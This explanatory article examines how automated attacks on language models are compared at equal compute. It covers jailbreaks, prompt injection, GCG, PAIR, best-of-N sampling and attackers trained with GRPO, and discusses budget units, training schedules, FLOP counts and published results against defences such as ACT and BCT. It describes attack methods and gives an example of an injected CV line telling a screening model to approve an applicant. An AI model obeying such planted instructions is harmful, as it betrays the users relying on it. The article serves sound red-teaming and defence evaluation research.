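# Comparing automated attacks on language models at equal compute: matching budgets and deciding when to stop

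## What automated attacks are and what they consume

An automated attack on a language model is a program that produces inputs meant to make the model behave in ways its developer or user would not want. Researchers run these attacks to find weaknesses and test protective measures, a practice they call red teaming. Most of these attacks succeed more often when they run for longer, so any comparison between two attacks or two protective measures depends on how much compute each attack had available.

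Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of these defences were originally reported to keep attack success near zero. The team adapted its attacks to each defence and ran them with generous budgets, and success rose above 90% for most of the 12. Because adaptation and compute changed together, the result doesn't show how much of the rise came from compute alone. Finding that out requires counting what an attack consumes.

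### The basic terms

The *target* is the language model under attack. In a *jailbreak*, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, roughly defines it, the model's own user tries to get around restrictions on what the model will produce. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker slips instructions into the text that an application passes to the model. A user can do this directly, but experiments more often study the indirect kind, where a third party plants the instructions in a web page, an email or a document. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve them. The model may obey because it has no built-in boundary between the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's text.

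A *defence* is any measure that makes such attacks harder. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test suite, separates model-level defences, which change the target itself, for example through further training, from system-level defences, such as filters on its inputs and outputs. A target is "undefended" as released and "defended" once researchers have added the defence they want to test.

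A *judge* then decides whether an attack worked. The judge can be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, or another language model with written criteria. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the judge finds a success. A test case is one harmful request or, in prompt injection, one pairing of a user's task with an attacker's instruction.

ASR depends on the judge as well as the attack. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automated judges the same responses from two models under one attack. The rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two of the judges gave opposite rankings of which model was more vulnerable. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens (word fragments) the target may generate can also shift ASR by up to 30% when simple phrase matching is used to judge success. Giving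 attacks equal budgets does not correct for differences in the judge or the token limit.

The number of attempts matters most when comparing attacks at equal compute. The attack success rate ASR@k counts a case as a success if any of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that when p is 1%, 90 attempts give about 60%, with no improvement in the attack itself. But real cases differ in difficulty, which the average hides. An ASR@1 of 1% could also mean that the attack always succeeds on one case in a hundred and never on the rest, in which case 90 attempts still give 1%.

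### Four families of attack

The attacks that need the least compute use fixed templates. A person writes a wrapper once, and the program pastes each request into it. Each case takes one call to the target (one generated response) and one verdict from the judge. Templates don't react to the target, so testing with them reveals little about how well a defence would resist an attacker who adapts. Nasr and colleagues tested two prompt-based defences and measured attack success rates as low as 1% with a benchmark's static attacks, but above 95% on both defences with an adaptive search.

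Repeated sampling runs a simple attack many times. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a "best-of-N" attack as a way of encoding the request plus a search that draws N samples and keeps the first success. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which gave the family its name, the samples are altered copies of one request. The prompt, the target or the defence must vary randomly between tries, or a larger N only repeats the same trial. The target's ordinary randomness can be enough. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta. Single responses produced no successes, but with 100 responses per request, the stricter of two judges counted successes on half the requests. Some of those successes may be judge errors, because picking the best of 100 responses also picks out the ones a judge is most likely to misclassify.

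Search attacks work on each request separately and use feedback from earlier tries to choose the next. Some need access to the target's internals. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) improves a short suffix added to the request, using gradients, which indicate how a change of wording would alter the target's output. Nasr and colleagues give its standard budget as 500 steps of 512 queries, or 256,000 queries for a 20-token suffix. Most of these queries return only a score, so counting written responses leaves out nearly all the computation. Other searches need only the target's text output. In PAIR, an *attacker model* (a language model that writes attack texts) revises its attempt after reading the target's reply. Nguyen and colleagues ran PAIR with at most nine target responses per request, but their attacker model had 13 billion parameters, compared with 7 or 8 billion for the targets, and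 another model judged every round.

The fourth family trains the attacker model itself by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and makes similar ones more likely. Much of the compute therefore goes into training, before the test begins. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a method for attacking prompt-injection defences, used 15,000 target calls for training and then 10 per test case. PAIR needed no training but averaged 43.8 calls per case on the same 1,700 cases. On these figures, the trained attacker uses fewer calls in total once the test exceeds about 440 cases. It used 32,000 calls on the full test, compared with PAIR's 74,460, but PAIR would use fewer on a test of 100 cases.

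### One training update, step by step

The usual training method for such attackers is GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for teaching models mathematics. Applied to an attacker, one update goes like this:

1. The attacker model reads a test case and writes a *group* of different attack texts, the candidates. Yin and colleagues use groups of 15.
2. The program sends each candidate to the target and collects one response for each.
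3. The judge scores each response, in the simplest scheme 1 for success and 0 for failure. These scores are the rewards.
4. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The result is the candidate's *advantage*.
5. The training code adjusts the attacker's weights so that candidates with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. A cap limits how much the update can gain from any single candidate, and standard GRPO adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

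The target's weights never change, and the attacker needs nothing from the target except its responses. In symbols, for candidate i with reward r_i, the advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A group of four shows what follows from this.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
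| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When all four rewards are the same, each equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the attacker learns nothing from the group. *DAPO* (2025), which modifies GRPO, makes this point about mathematics questions that a model always gets right. The drift penalty can still move the weights slightly, but it carries no information about the target. Each of the four rows uses four candidates, four target calls and four verdicts, but the attacker learns only from an *informative group*, one with both successes and failures. Such groups can be rare against a strong defence.

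Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare successes more weight. A lone success gets an advantage of 1.73 in a group of four and would get 3.87 in a group of 16. Some researchers want to drop the division because of this bias, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that questions with a few correct answers among many wrong ones would then count for less. This matters for an attacker facing a good defence, who learns mostly from those few successes.

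The division also makes small bonuses in the reward matter more than they appear to. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, add 0.1 to the reward when the target also completes the user's legitimate task. If all four attacks fail but one response earns the bonus, the rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. After the division the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58, so the attacker gets a full-sized update unrelated to breaking the defence.

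### What one can count

Researchers have at least nine units to choose from when they state a budget.

| Quantity | One unit | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | one change to the attacker's weights | group size, and groups discarded before the update |
| Candidates | one attack text generated and tried | text length and the effort of producing it |
| Target calls | one response from the target | work by the attacker and judge, and score-only queries |
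| Attacker calls | one generation by the attacker model | everything, for attacks without such a model |
| Judge calls | one verdict | the difference between a phrase check and a large model |
| Tokens | one word fragment read or written | the size of the model doing the reading or writing |
| FLOPs | one arithmetic operation | query limits and prices |
| GPU-hours | one processor running for an hour | the speed of the chip and quality of the code |
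| Money | one dollar | changes in price, and discounts |

Some of these quantities can be converted into each other within a single experiment. Shah and colleagues train each attacker on 100 cases, with 3 passes over them, 4 repeats and 16 candidates per group. That makes 1,200 updates and 19,200 candidates, each with one target call. The conversion no longer holds when the procedure changes. Under "dynamic sampling", the remedy in *DAPO*, the program discards groups with identical rewards and draws more until the batch is full. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that reports of such runs usually count learning steps, and that there may be, for example, five times as many sampling steps. The gap grows as success gets rarer. By that paper's formula, collecting at least one success and one failure takes about 10 samples on average when 10% of attempts succeed, and about 100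 when 1% do. One run of 1,200 updates could therefore make many times more target calls than another.

### Comparing attacks and comparing defences

A study can run several attack methods against one target to learn which method is best, or one attack method against several defences to learn which defence resists it best. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish these as claims about the efficacy of attacks and claims about the safety of systems. They warn that the rates being compared often measure different things, as in a drug trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Comparing one attack's ASR@10 with another's ASR@1 is the same mistake.

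To find out which attack is best, a comparison keeps the target, its defence, the test cases and the judge fixed, and gives each method equal compute, meaning the same amount of some shared unit. That unit is hard to find because the families of attack use different resources. Matching the number of final attempts isn't enough. In the experiments of Yin and colleagues, PAIR's average ASR@1 against one defended model is 0.16 and the trained attacker's is 0.87. PAIR's single counted attempt follows a search of about 44 target calls on the same case, while the trained attacker makes its attempt without searching on that case, after thousands of calls on other cases.

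The budget can also change which attack ranks higher. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks against the open model Vicuna-7B, one that rewords the request and one that wraps it in a fictional story. Rewording led by 32 percentage points when it could draw up to 25 target responses and the story attack could draw only one. It trailed by 50 points when each could draw up to five. The change also cut the number of separate rewording searches from five to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal, but both rankings depend on the test settings as well as the attacks.

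To compare defences, researchers keep the attack method, its settings, the cases and the judge fixed. Equal compute then usually means an equal *schedule*, a training length fixed in advance. Shah and colleagues do this for five models, each undefended and with two defences, and train a separate attacker for every combination, or *cell*. The choice of compute unit matters less here because the same method runs in every cell, so equal schedules give equal numbers of candidates and target calls. FLOPs can still differ, since the models differ in size and a refusal may be much shorter than a full answer. The amount the attacker learns can also differ, because a strong defence leaves fewer informative groups.

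The two comparisons also have different budget requirements. A ranking of attacks can be useful at a small budget if its readers care about small budgets. Showing that a defence works requires an attack strong enough that it could have broken the defence, so giving every defence the same weak attack provides little evidence that any of them works. Nasr and colleagues go further and assume an attacker with a large amount of compute, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, however much compute it takes to break.

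Researchers can match budgets in four ways. They can give every target the same training schedule, as Shah and colleagues do. They can match total FLOPs, counting the work of the attacker, the target and the judge. They can match the number of calls to the target. *Fair ASR* (2026) does this, arguing that FLOPs combine resources with different practical limits and that people outside the company usually can't compute them for a closed model. Or they can give each attack as large a budget as it needs, either by keeping the settings from its original paper, as *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) does, or by running it until more effort stops helping.

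## Giving every target the same training schedule

The simplest way to match budgets is to use the same training length for every target. Researchers first train attackers against undefended targets to find a schedule long enough to reach reward saturation, the point where average reward stops rising. They then train a fresh attacker on that schedule against each target, defended or not. Shah and colleagues followed this rule in their prompt-injection experiments and describe the result as an "equal-compute budget".

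### The case for a common schedule

Fixing the training length in advance prevents researchers from choosing stopping points that favour their own defence. People who test a defence have often designed it themselves. If they decide when to stop each run separately, they may end the attack on their own defence while the success rate is still low and let the attack on a rival defence run longer. They can do this without intending to mislead, because the success rate rises and falls during training and a low stretch can look like a natural place to stop.

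*A Few Steps Further* (2026) also uses a fixed training schedule, but for a different kind of attack, in which the attacker retrains the target itself on harmful examples. All 96 attack runs last 3,375 updates, with no early stopping. The study evaluates 2,016 checkpoints (saved versions of the model), an average of 21 per run, which shows how the attack progressed as well as where it ended.

A common schedule usually comes with a common learning rate, group size and reward. When these are shared, a gap between two cells can't be the result of someone working harder on one attack. The total compute is also known before the first run starts, which helps when a study has many cells.

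The result on the undefended model also shows whether the attack is strong enough to be informative. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a separate attacker against each of four versions of the open model Qwen3.6-27B. They followed the official code for PISmith, the trained attacker described above, and used 100 training cases per attacker. Each attacker then had ten attempts at each of 1,024 test cases. ASR@10 was 97.9% on the undefended model, 94.0% against an earlier defence called Meta-SecAlign, 61.2% against a defence trained with GRPO, and 9.0% against SecOPD, the team's own method.

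The 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign is as useful a check as the 97.9%. A simpler adaptive attack had reached only 5.5% against that model, so the PISmith recipe can clearly break a model that resists weaker attacks. That makes it harder to dismiss the 9.0% as the product of an attack that only works on unprotected models. A common schedule can't rule out that an attacker needs longer against SecOPD than against the other three.

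### How Shah and colleagues set their schedules

Shah and colleagues tested two defences on five reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Both defences use pairs of prompts, one clean and one containing an attack. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to give the same output to the attacked prompt as it gave to the clean one. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the model's internal activations to match across the two prompts at the last few tokens (typically about six) before the answer begins.

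Each model is tested undefended, with ACT and with BCT, which gives 15 cells for prompt injection and another 15 for jailbreaks. The attackers for the two tracks differ in subject and in other ways.

The prompt-injection attacker is a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It writes a suffix for the document the target is processing, meant to make the target begin its response with a fixed word. The attacker's prompt contains four examples from a pool of 16 hand-written injections. After the first visit to a case, the prompt also contains the best suffix found so far for that case. The reward is 1 for a success, plus the 0.1 bonus for completing the user's task. A failed suffix that copies an example word for word loses 0.5.

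The jailbreak attacker has 7 billion parameters and works in sessions of up to five rounds. After each round, it receives the target's reply and a score between 0 and 1 from StrongReject, a trained judge of harmful compliance, and then tries again. The reward for a session is its highest score in any round, so an early success still counts even if later rounds score lower.

| | Prompt injection | Jailbreaks |
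|---|---|---|
| Training cases | 100 | 15 |
| Visits to each case | 3 passes × 4 repeats = 12 | 3 passes = 3 |
| Updates | 1,200 | 45 |
| Group for one update | 16 candidates | 8 sessions of up to 5 rounds |
| Candidate-response pairs in training | 19,200 | about 1,800 |
| Pairs per training case | 192 | 120 |
| Attempts per test case | 8 | 40 (8 sessions × 5 rounds) |
| Attempts on held-out cases | 108 × 8 = 864 | 85 × 40 = 3,400 |

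As described, the program makes one update per harmful behaviour on each of three passes over 15 behaviours, for a total of 45 updates. The prompt-injection attacker therefore gets about 27 times as many updates and 11 times as many candidates.

Shah and colleagues also give different reasons for the two schedules. For prompt injection, they cite reward saturation on undefended targets. For jailbreaks, they began with 100 training behaviours, found that this "led to lower efficiency and poorer results", and cut the number to 15. That may have been a sensible way to get a better attacker, but it gives no reason to think that rewards had levelled off after 45 updates on any target.

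The jailbreak attacker also relies more on search at test time. It makes nearly twice as many attempts on the held-out behaviours as it made in all of training, and within each session it learns from the target's replies. Both attackers use the same peak learning rate, so 45 updates can change the weights much less than 1,200 updates can. Test-time search probably accounts for a good part of the jailbreak results, but measuring how much would require a run with an untrained attacker.

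A schedule can also be set from a call budget, without a reward curve. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) allows two of its trained attackers 80 target calls per case, or five passes with groups of 16. The prompt-injection attackers in the ledger above get 192 calls per case, so "trained to a fixed schedule" can describe quite different amounts of effort.

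### Results on the five models

The table below gives ASR@8 for prompt injection on the 108 held-out cases. The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals.

| Target | Undefended | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100.0% [96.6, 100.0] | 63.0% [53.6, 71.5] | 80.6% [72.1, 86.9] |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3% [90.9, 98.6] | 59.3% [49.8, 68.1] | 94.4% [88.4, 97.4] |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.9% [81.5, 99.8] | 49.5% [42.1, 59.1] | 41.7% [32.8, 51.1] |
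| GPT-OSS-20B | 100.0% [96.6, 100.0] | 37.0% [28.5, 46.4] | 57.4% [48.0, 66.3] |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 100.0% [96.6, 100.0] | 100.0% [96.6, 100.0] | 100.0% [96.6, 100.0] |

ACT is clearly the stronger defence on Qwen3-8B, where the two intervals are far apart. On Qwen3-1.7B and GPT-OSS-20B, the intervals only just fail to overlap. BCT has the lower figure on Phi-4-reasoning, but the intervals overlap, and BCT also made that model nearly useless for ordinary work by cutting its accuracy on clean tasks from 69.6% to 6.7%. Neither defence protects Gemma.

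Fixed attacks gave very different results on the same benchmark. Against Qwen3-8B with BCT, they succeeded 2.5% of the time on average, compared with 94.4% for the trained attacker with eight tries. On GPT-OSS-20B, fixed attacks succeeded less often against BCT than against ACT (27.6% versus 39.3%), but trained attacks succeeded more often against BCT. Because the attackers were trained on the same schedule, ACT's lead against them can't be explained by a longer or better-tuned attack on BCT.

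The jailbreak figures are for 40 attempts per behaviour. The ACT and BCT figures cover the 85 held-out behaviours, while the undefended column also includes the 15 that the attacker trained on.

| Target | Undefended | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% [96, 100] | 14% [8, 24] | 31% [22, 42] |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% [96, 100] | 0% [0, 4] | 31% [22, 42] |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% [92, 99] | 0% [0, 4] | 6% [3, 13] |
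| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% [88, 97] | 1% [0, 7] | 1% [0, 7] |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 88% [84, 92] | 30% [21, 41] | 58% [47, 68] |

Both defences look much stronger here than against prompt injection. But the attackers had different schedules, sizes, rewards and numbers of attempts, so this doesn't show that jailbreaks are easier to defend against. Results can be compared only within a table, where every target had the same schedule.

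An attacker can do much better on the behaviours it trained on than on others. Against Phi-4-reasoning with BCT, it broke 67% of its 15 training behaviours (interval 42% to 85%) but only 6% of the rest. Shah and colleagues report a pooled figure of 15.3% for this cell, with about two thirds of the successes coming from the training behaviours. The 67% is more relevant to the threat of an attacker who prepares for one specific request, though it rests on only 15 behaviours.

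The intervals in both tables are also narrower than the real uncertainty. They account for the choice of test cases but not for variation between training runs, and a second run in the same cell could produce a better or worse attacker. Such differences can be large. In *RL-ATTACK* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train attackers to make small edits to text, four checkpoints all had an accuracy of 0.68 on a check during training, but their accuracy on held-out cases ranged from 0.02 to 0.22. Two or three training runs per cell would make it easier to tell whether a gap like the one on Qwen3-1.7B is real.

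The near-100% results on undefended models are weaker evidence for the prompt-injection attack than they appear. Shah and colleagues report that hand-written injections already reached 82% to 88% on the same targets, and the attacker was given similar texts as examples. If each try had an independent 82% chance of success, at least one of eight tries would almost certainly succeed without any training. The undefended results therefore show that the attack pipeline works, but not that 1,200 updates made the attacker stronger. Testing that requires comparing the trained attacker with an untrained one, as *RL-ATTACK* does. In one of its settings, the target kept 84.0% accuracy against the trained attacker and 84.4% against the untrained one, so training had added almost nothing.

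The better evidence that the prompt-injection attack is strong is its success against defended models. Gemma with ACT had let through only 2.0% of the fixed attacks on the same benchmark, but the trained attacker succeeded on nearly every case. The schedule was clearly long enough for the defended models that the attack broke. It is unclear whether it was long enough for targets with middling results, such as the 37.0% on GPT-OSS-20B with ACT.

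A common schedule also doesn't control for the effort put into each defence. Shah and colleagues tuned several of ACT's training settings for each model, looking for the largest change that kept the model's output stable, but used largely the same recipe for BCT throughout. They also report that other BCT settings on Phi-4-reasoning preserved more of the model's usefulness but made it less robust to adaptive attack, so they had seen adaptive results for more than one version of that defence. This doesn't make the ranking wrong, but the attacks on ACT and BCT were more evenly matched than the work that went into the two defences.

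### Conflicting figures and missing curves

Two tables in the paper disagree on some results. For prompt injection on Gemma, one lists 100.0% for both defences, while the other lists 96.3% for ACT and 98.1% for BCT, differences of four and two cases out of 108. Both defences look ineffective in either table, but only the second table supports the paper's statement that ACT is slightly stronger on Gemma. For BCT on Phi-4-reasoning, the tables list 41.7% and 42.6%, a difference of one case.

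Other Phi-4 figures can't be right as labelled. ACT's result on the training cases is 50.2%, which is impossible with 100 cases. It could be an average over several runs, or the number of cases could be different. In the pooled jailbreak results, Gemma with ACT has a rate of 33% and an interval of 29% to 37%, but 100 behaviours would give an interval of roughly 25% to 43%. ACT stays ahead of BCT on Gemma even with the wider interval, so these errors matter more for anyone reusing the numbers than for the paper's main conclusions.

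The missing reward curves are a bigger problem. Shah and colleagues use them to justify the 1,200 updates and to argue that ACT's advantage on Gemma is more visible in the rewards than in the final ASR, but none of the paper's ten figures shows a reward curve. On timing, they say only that successes had become frequent by about update 200, a sixth of the way through, and they don't specify the target.

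Without the curves, it's hard to know how much margin the schedule has. Five undefended models may saturate at different updates, and a schedule that suits the quickest would then be too short for the slowest. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found similar differences between groups of tasks in *AutoDojo*, a test suite for attacks on AI agents. They used a search attack, which revises an injection over several iterations, against one agent with one defence. Success on the banking and Slack tasks levelled off by six iterations, while the travel tasks made most of their gains between six and twelve. The combined rate rose only from 26.0% at two iterations to 30.8% at twelve, so an average curve could easily have hidden the late improvement. Printing one curve per target, and stating which one determined the schedule, would take little space.

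### What an equal schedule equalises

In the prompt-injection track, every attacker gets the same number of updates, candidates and target calls. In the jailbreak track, attackers get the same number of updates but may make different numbers of calls, because sessions have "up to" five rounds. If sessions end early after a success, attackers facing weak targets would make fewer than 1,800 calls.

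Early success also makes later success easier, even when attackers follow the same schedule and produce the same number of candidates. The jailbreak attacker draws some of its examples from a growing pool of its own successes, and falls back on a fixed set while that pool is sparse. An attacker facing an undefended model soon has plenty of tailored examples, while one facing a strong defence may keep seeing the same generic ones.

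The same training schedule does not equalize FLOPs either. FLOPs grow roughly with the number of parameters the target uses to produce each token, and model names are a poor guide to that number. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its component networks. It has 20.9 billion parameters but uses 3.6 billion per token, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It therefore needs about twice as much compute per token as Qwen3-1.7B, rather than the roughly twelve times implied by its name, and less than half as much as Qwen3-8B. Gemma-4-E4B has 8 billion parameters, of which 4.5 billion are "effective". The rest belong to large tables used only for quick lookups, according to Google DeepMind's description of the model.

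Response length can affect compute as much as model size does. If Qwen3-1.7B answers in 500 tokens and Qwen3-8B reasons for 2,000, each call to the larger model takes about 19 times the computation. Short refusals can create a similar gap between the defended and undefended versions of one model. *AutoPI* (2026), a comparison of prompt-injection attacks on agents, counts the tokens that all the models in an attack generate for each target call. For one attacker, the count grew from 2,500 to an average of 11,500 over a run, so two attempts by the same attacker can use very different amounts of compute. *A Few Steps Further* describes its count of training tokens as a measure of exposure rather than an estimate of total compute.

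How much this mismatch matters depends on the claim. For comparing how well ACT and BCT protect Qwen3-8B, it's reasonable to give both attackers the same number of tries and ignore the length of the replies, since an outside attacker would mostly care about the number of tries. The mismatch is more serious for a claim that one model resists attack better than another at equal compute. An attacker with a fixed amount of hardware could run many more updates against Qwen3-1.7B than against Qwen3-8B, and a common schedule doesn't account for that.

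## Matching attacks by floating-point operations

Counting floating-point operations (FLOPs) puts different kinds of attack, and targets of different sizes, on one scale. A gradient step, a text from an attacker model and a reply from the target all use additions and multiplications, so researchers can count these operations and give two different attacks the same total.

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compare this total with the "work factor" in computer security, which is the computation an adversary needs to break a system. Security engineers ask both whether an attack is possible and whether a realistic adversary has the resources to carry it out. By that standard, a model that is broken on the tenth attempt is safer than one broken on the first, although both count as failures under ASR@10. A defence could therefore be worth having even if it only increases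 the computation an attack needs.

### Where the idea came from

In a 2024 post, *We need a science of evals*, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, suggested stating how many FLOPs the best known methods need to produce a behaviour for the first time. In the forum discussion, one participant proposed comparing red-teaming methods this way, so that testers could describe a model as robust to a certain number of FLOPs of the best known attack. Another objected that FLOPs measure computation and not how well an attack searches. That is true, but FLOPs can still serve as a budget, because the comparison is meant to find which attack succeeds more often when both use the same amount of computation.

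Other researchers soon measured attacks in FLOPs too. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) plotted attack success against attack FLOPs. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) used total FLOPs as the attacker's budget in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. The toolbox *AdversariaLLM* (2025) records queries, time and FLOPs.

### The cost of one step

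When a language model reads or writes text, the computation (a forward pass) costs about

C ≈ 2NL

A forward pass takes about 2NL floating-point operations (FLOPs), where N is the number of parameters and L is the number of tokens. The factor of 2 counts roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. A backward pass, which computes gradients, takes about twice as many FLOPs as a forward pass.

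Ehghaghi and colleagues apply this rule to three attacks. The first is a template attack that picks one of eight wrappers at random for each attempt. Its count covers the target's reply and the judge's reading of it. PAIR's count also includes its attacker model. For GCG, the gradient search, the count covers one backward pass and 128 trial suffixes at every step, and then a reply and the judge's reading of it. The team counts the backward pass as three forward passes instead of two, to cover some extra work specific to GCG. This makes little difference, because the 128 trials account for nearly 98% of the search compute.

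The table shows the calculation for one step, with a target and a judge of 8 billion parameters each. The lengths are midpoints of the averages in the paper: 250 tokens for a reply, 2,000 for the judge's input, and 100 for the text that GCG optimises. A TFLOP is a trillion FLOPs.

| Work | Calculation | TFLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Target writes one reply | 2 × 8 billion × 250 | 4 |
| Judge reads the prompt and reply | 2 × 8 billion × 2,000 | 32 |
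| GCG searches for a better suffix | (128 + 3) × 2 × 8 billion × 100 | about 210 |

A template attempt therefore takes 36 TFLOPs, and a GCG step takes about 246 TFLOPs. A PAIR step takes 36 TFLOPs, plus 1.4 TFLOPs for every 100 tokens that its 7-billion-parameter attacker reads or writes.

These figures don't match the paper's own results. On one 8-billion-parameter model, the template attack reaches 50% success at an average of 9.2 TFLOPs, and GCG does so at 59.3. Each is about a quarter of the compute that a single step of that attack should take. The paper describes the stated lengths as exact token counts, but they may be character counts, since an English token averages about four characters. The judge also sees at most 2,500 characters of prompt and reply, so an average input of 2,000 tokens is unlikely. If every length is too large by the same factor, the ratios between the compute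 figures still hold, but the absolute figures need checking before anyone reuses them.

The formula may also underestimate the target's share, because it counts only the tokens the target writes. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) also count the tokens a model reads, and adjust for text it has already processed and stored. Counting a new 250-token prompt would raise the target's compute from 4 TFLOPs to 8.

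### Does the attacker pay for the judge?

In the worked example, the judge accounts for 32 of the 36 TFLOPs (89%) in a template attempt but only 13% of those in a GCG step. A GCG step uses about seven times as much compute as a template attempt if the judge is counted, and about 53 times as much if it isn't. A larger judge would also change the comparison. One with 70 billion parameters would raise the compute for a template attempt from 36 to 284 TFLOPs, even though the attack and the target stayed the same.

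Whether to count the judge's FLOPs depends on what the attack does with its verdicts. PAIR passes each verdict to the attacker model, so the judge is part of the attack. GCG chooses its suffixes by how likely they make a compliant opening, and needs a verdict only to know when to stop. Someone using templates could read the replies themselves or search them for refusal phrases, which uses almost no FLOPs. But reading takes time, and a person who draws 500 replies will probably want a program to pick out the useful ones. Boreiko and colleagues count the judge when it is part of the attack, which seems the better rule. Researchers who count it for every attack, as Ehghaghi and colleagues do, are measuring the compute used by their experiment as well as by the attack. They could easily report the total both with and without the judge.

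### Success as a function of compute

Ehghaghi and colleagues gave every attack up to ten queries per request and stopped after a success. They plotted the share of requests broken against the average compute per request. They call this plot a risk-compute curve and derive two summary figures from each one.

The first measure, the compute to 50% risk, is the average compute used per request at the smallest tested query limit that breaks at least half the requests. The average includes requests that never break, so the compute per success is higher. If half the requests break at an average of 40.9 TFLOPs per request, the attack has used about 82 TFLOPs per success. The measure also ignores how far past 50% the attack gets. A model that fails on 51% of first attempts and one that fails on 99% would have nearly the same value.

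The second, average efficiency, is the area under the curve divided by the largest average compute spent. This definition gives an average risk between 0 and 1, but the published values are in risk per TFLOP, which implies a second division by compute. That second division makes the measure sensitive to when the researchers stop the attack. If they run an attack for twice as long after it has stopped improving, its average efficiency falls by about half, even though the target has not changed.

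The study covers ten open models and two sets of harmful requests, with ten random seeds for each configuration. The table shows the main results on the 200 HarmBench requests. Each cell gives the TFLOPs needed for 50% risk, then the ASR after ten queries.

| Target | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B, base model | 59.3; 100% | 11.2; 100% | 9.2; 100% |
| Tulu3-8B, after supervised fine-tuning | not reached; 31% | not reached; 42% | 52.4; 50% |
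| Tulu3-8B, after preference training | 521.2; 52% | 79.9; 75% | 40.9; 67% |
| Tulu3-8B, after reinforcement learning | 503.6; 54% | 72.4; 79% | 25.7; 90% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0; 99% | 15.5; 99% | 8.2; 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 173.7; 81% | 33.9; 97% | 13.4; 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7; 73% | 38.9; 97% | 22.8; 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached; 36% | 31.3; 98% | 21.2; 86% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0; 67% | 44.8; 75% | 24.5; 83% |

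The four Tulu3 rows follow one model through its training. The ASR column already shows that the model is hardest to break after supervised fine-tuning, where it learns from example answers, and that the two later stages undo part of that protection. All four versions are the same size, so for a given attack the FLOPs count is close to a fixed multiple of the number of attempts. A whole curve is more useful here than one number, but a curve against attempts would work nearly as well as one against FLOPs. Counting FLOPs adds more when the attacks or models differ in how much compute each attempt takes.

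The Qwen2.5 rows are such a case. Going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raises the compute needed to reach 50% risk 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that greater size protects against high-compute attacks but does little against low-compute ones. Much of that contrast comes from the judge, which is the same size for every target and uses almost all the compute in a template attempt on the smallest model. The published totals imply about one attempt against the 0.5B model and two and a half against the 7B model, and each reply from the larger model takes 14 times the compute. Without the judge, the compute for the template attack would therefore rise roughly 35-fold, compared with about 60-fold for GCG, assuming both models write replies of similar length. The ASR figures support the conclusion better, since ten template attempts still succeed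 on 94% of requests to the 7B model.

SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training by reinforcement learning. After this training, PAIR needed about 40% more compute and templates 16% more, but GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. The team attributes this to the safety training having used attacks in natural language, while GCG produces strings unlike anything in that data. Under PAIR, the original model is harder to break at small budgets and SafeRL is harder to break at larger ones, so a comparison at a single budget could favour either model. The compute needed also varies by subject. For SafeRL under the template attack, reaching 50% risk takes about five times as much compute for harassment, the category that needs the most, as for cybercrime.

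The rankings were almost the same on the second set of 100 requests, from JailbreakBench, though some of its requests come from HarmBench.

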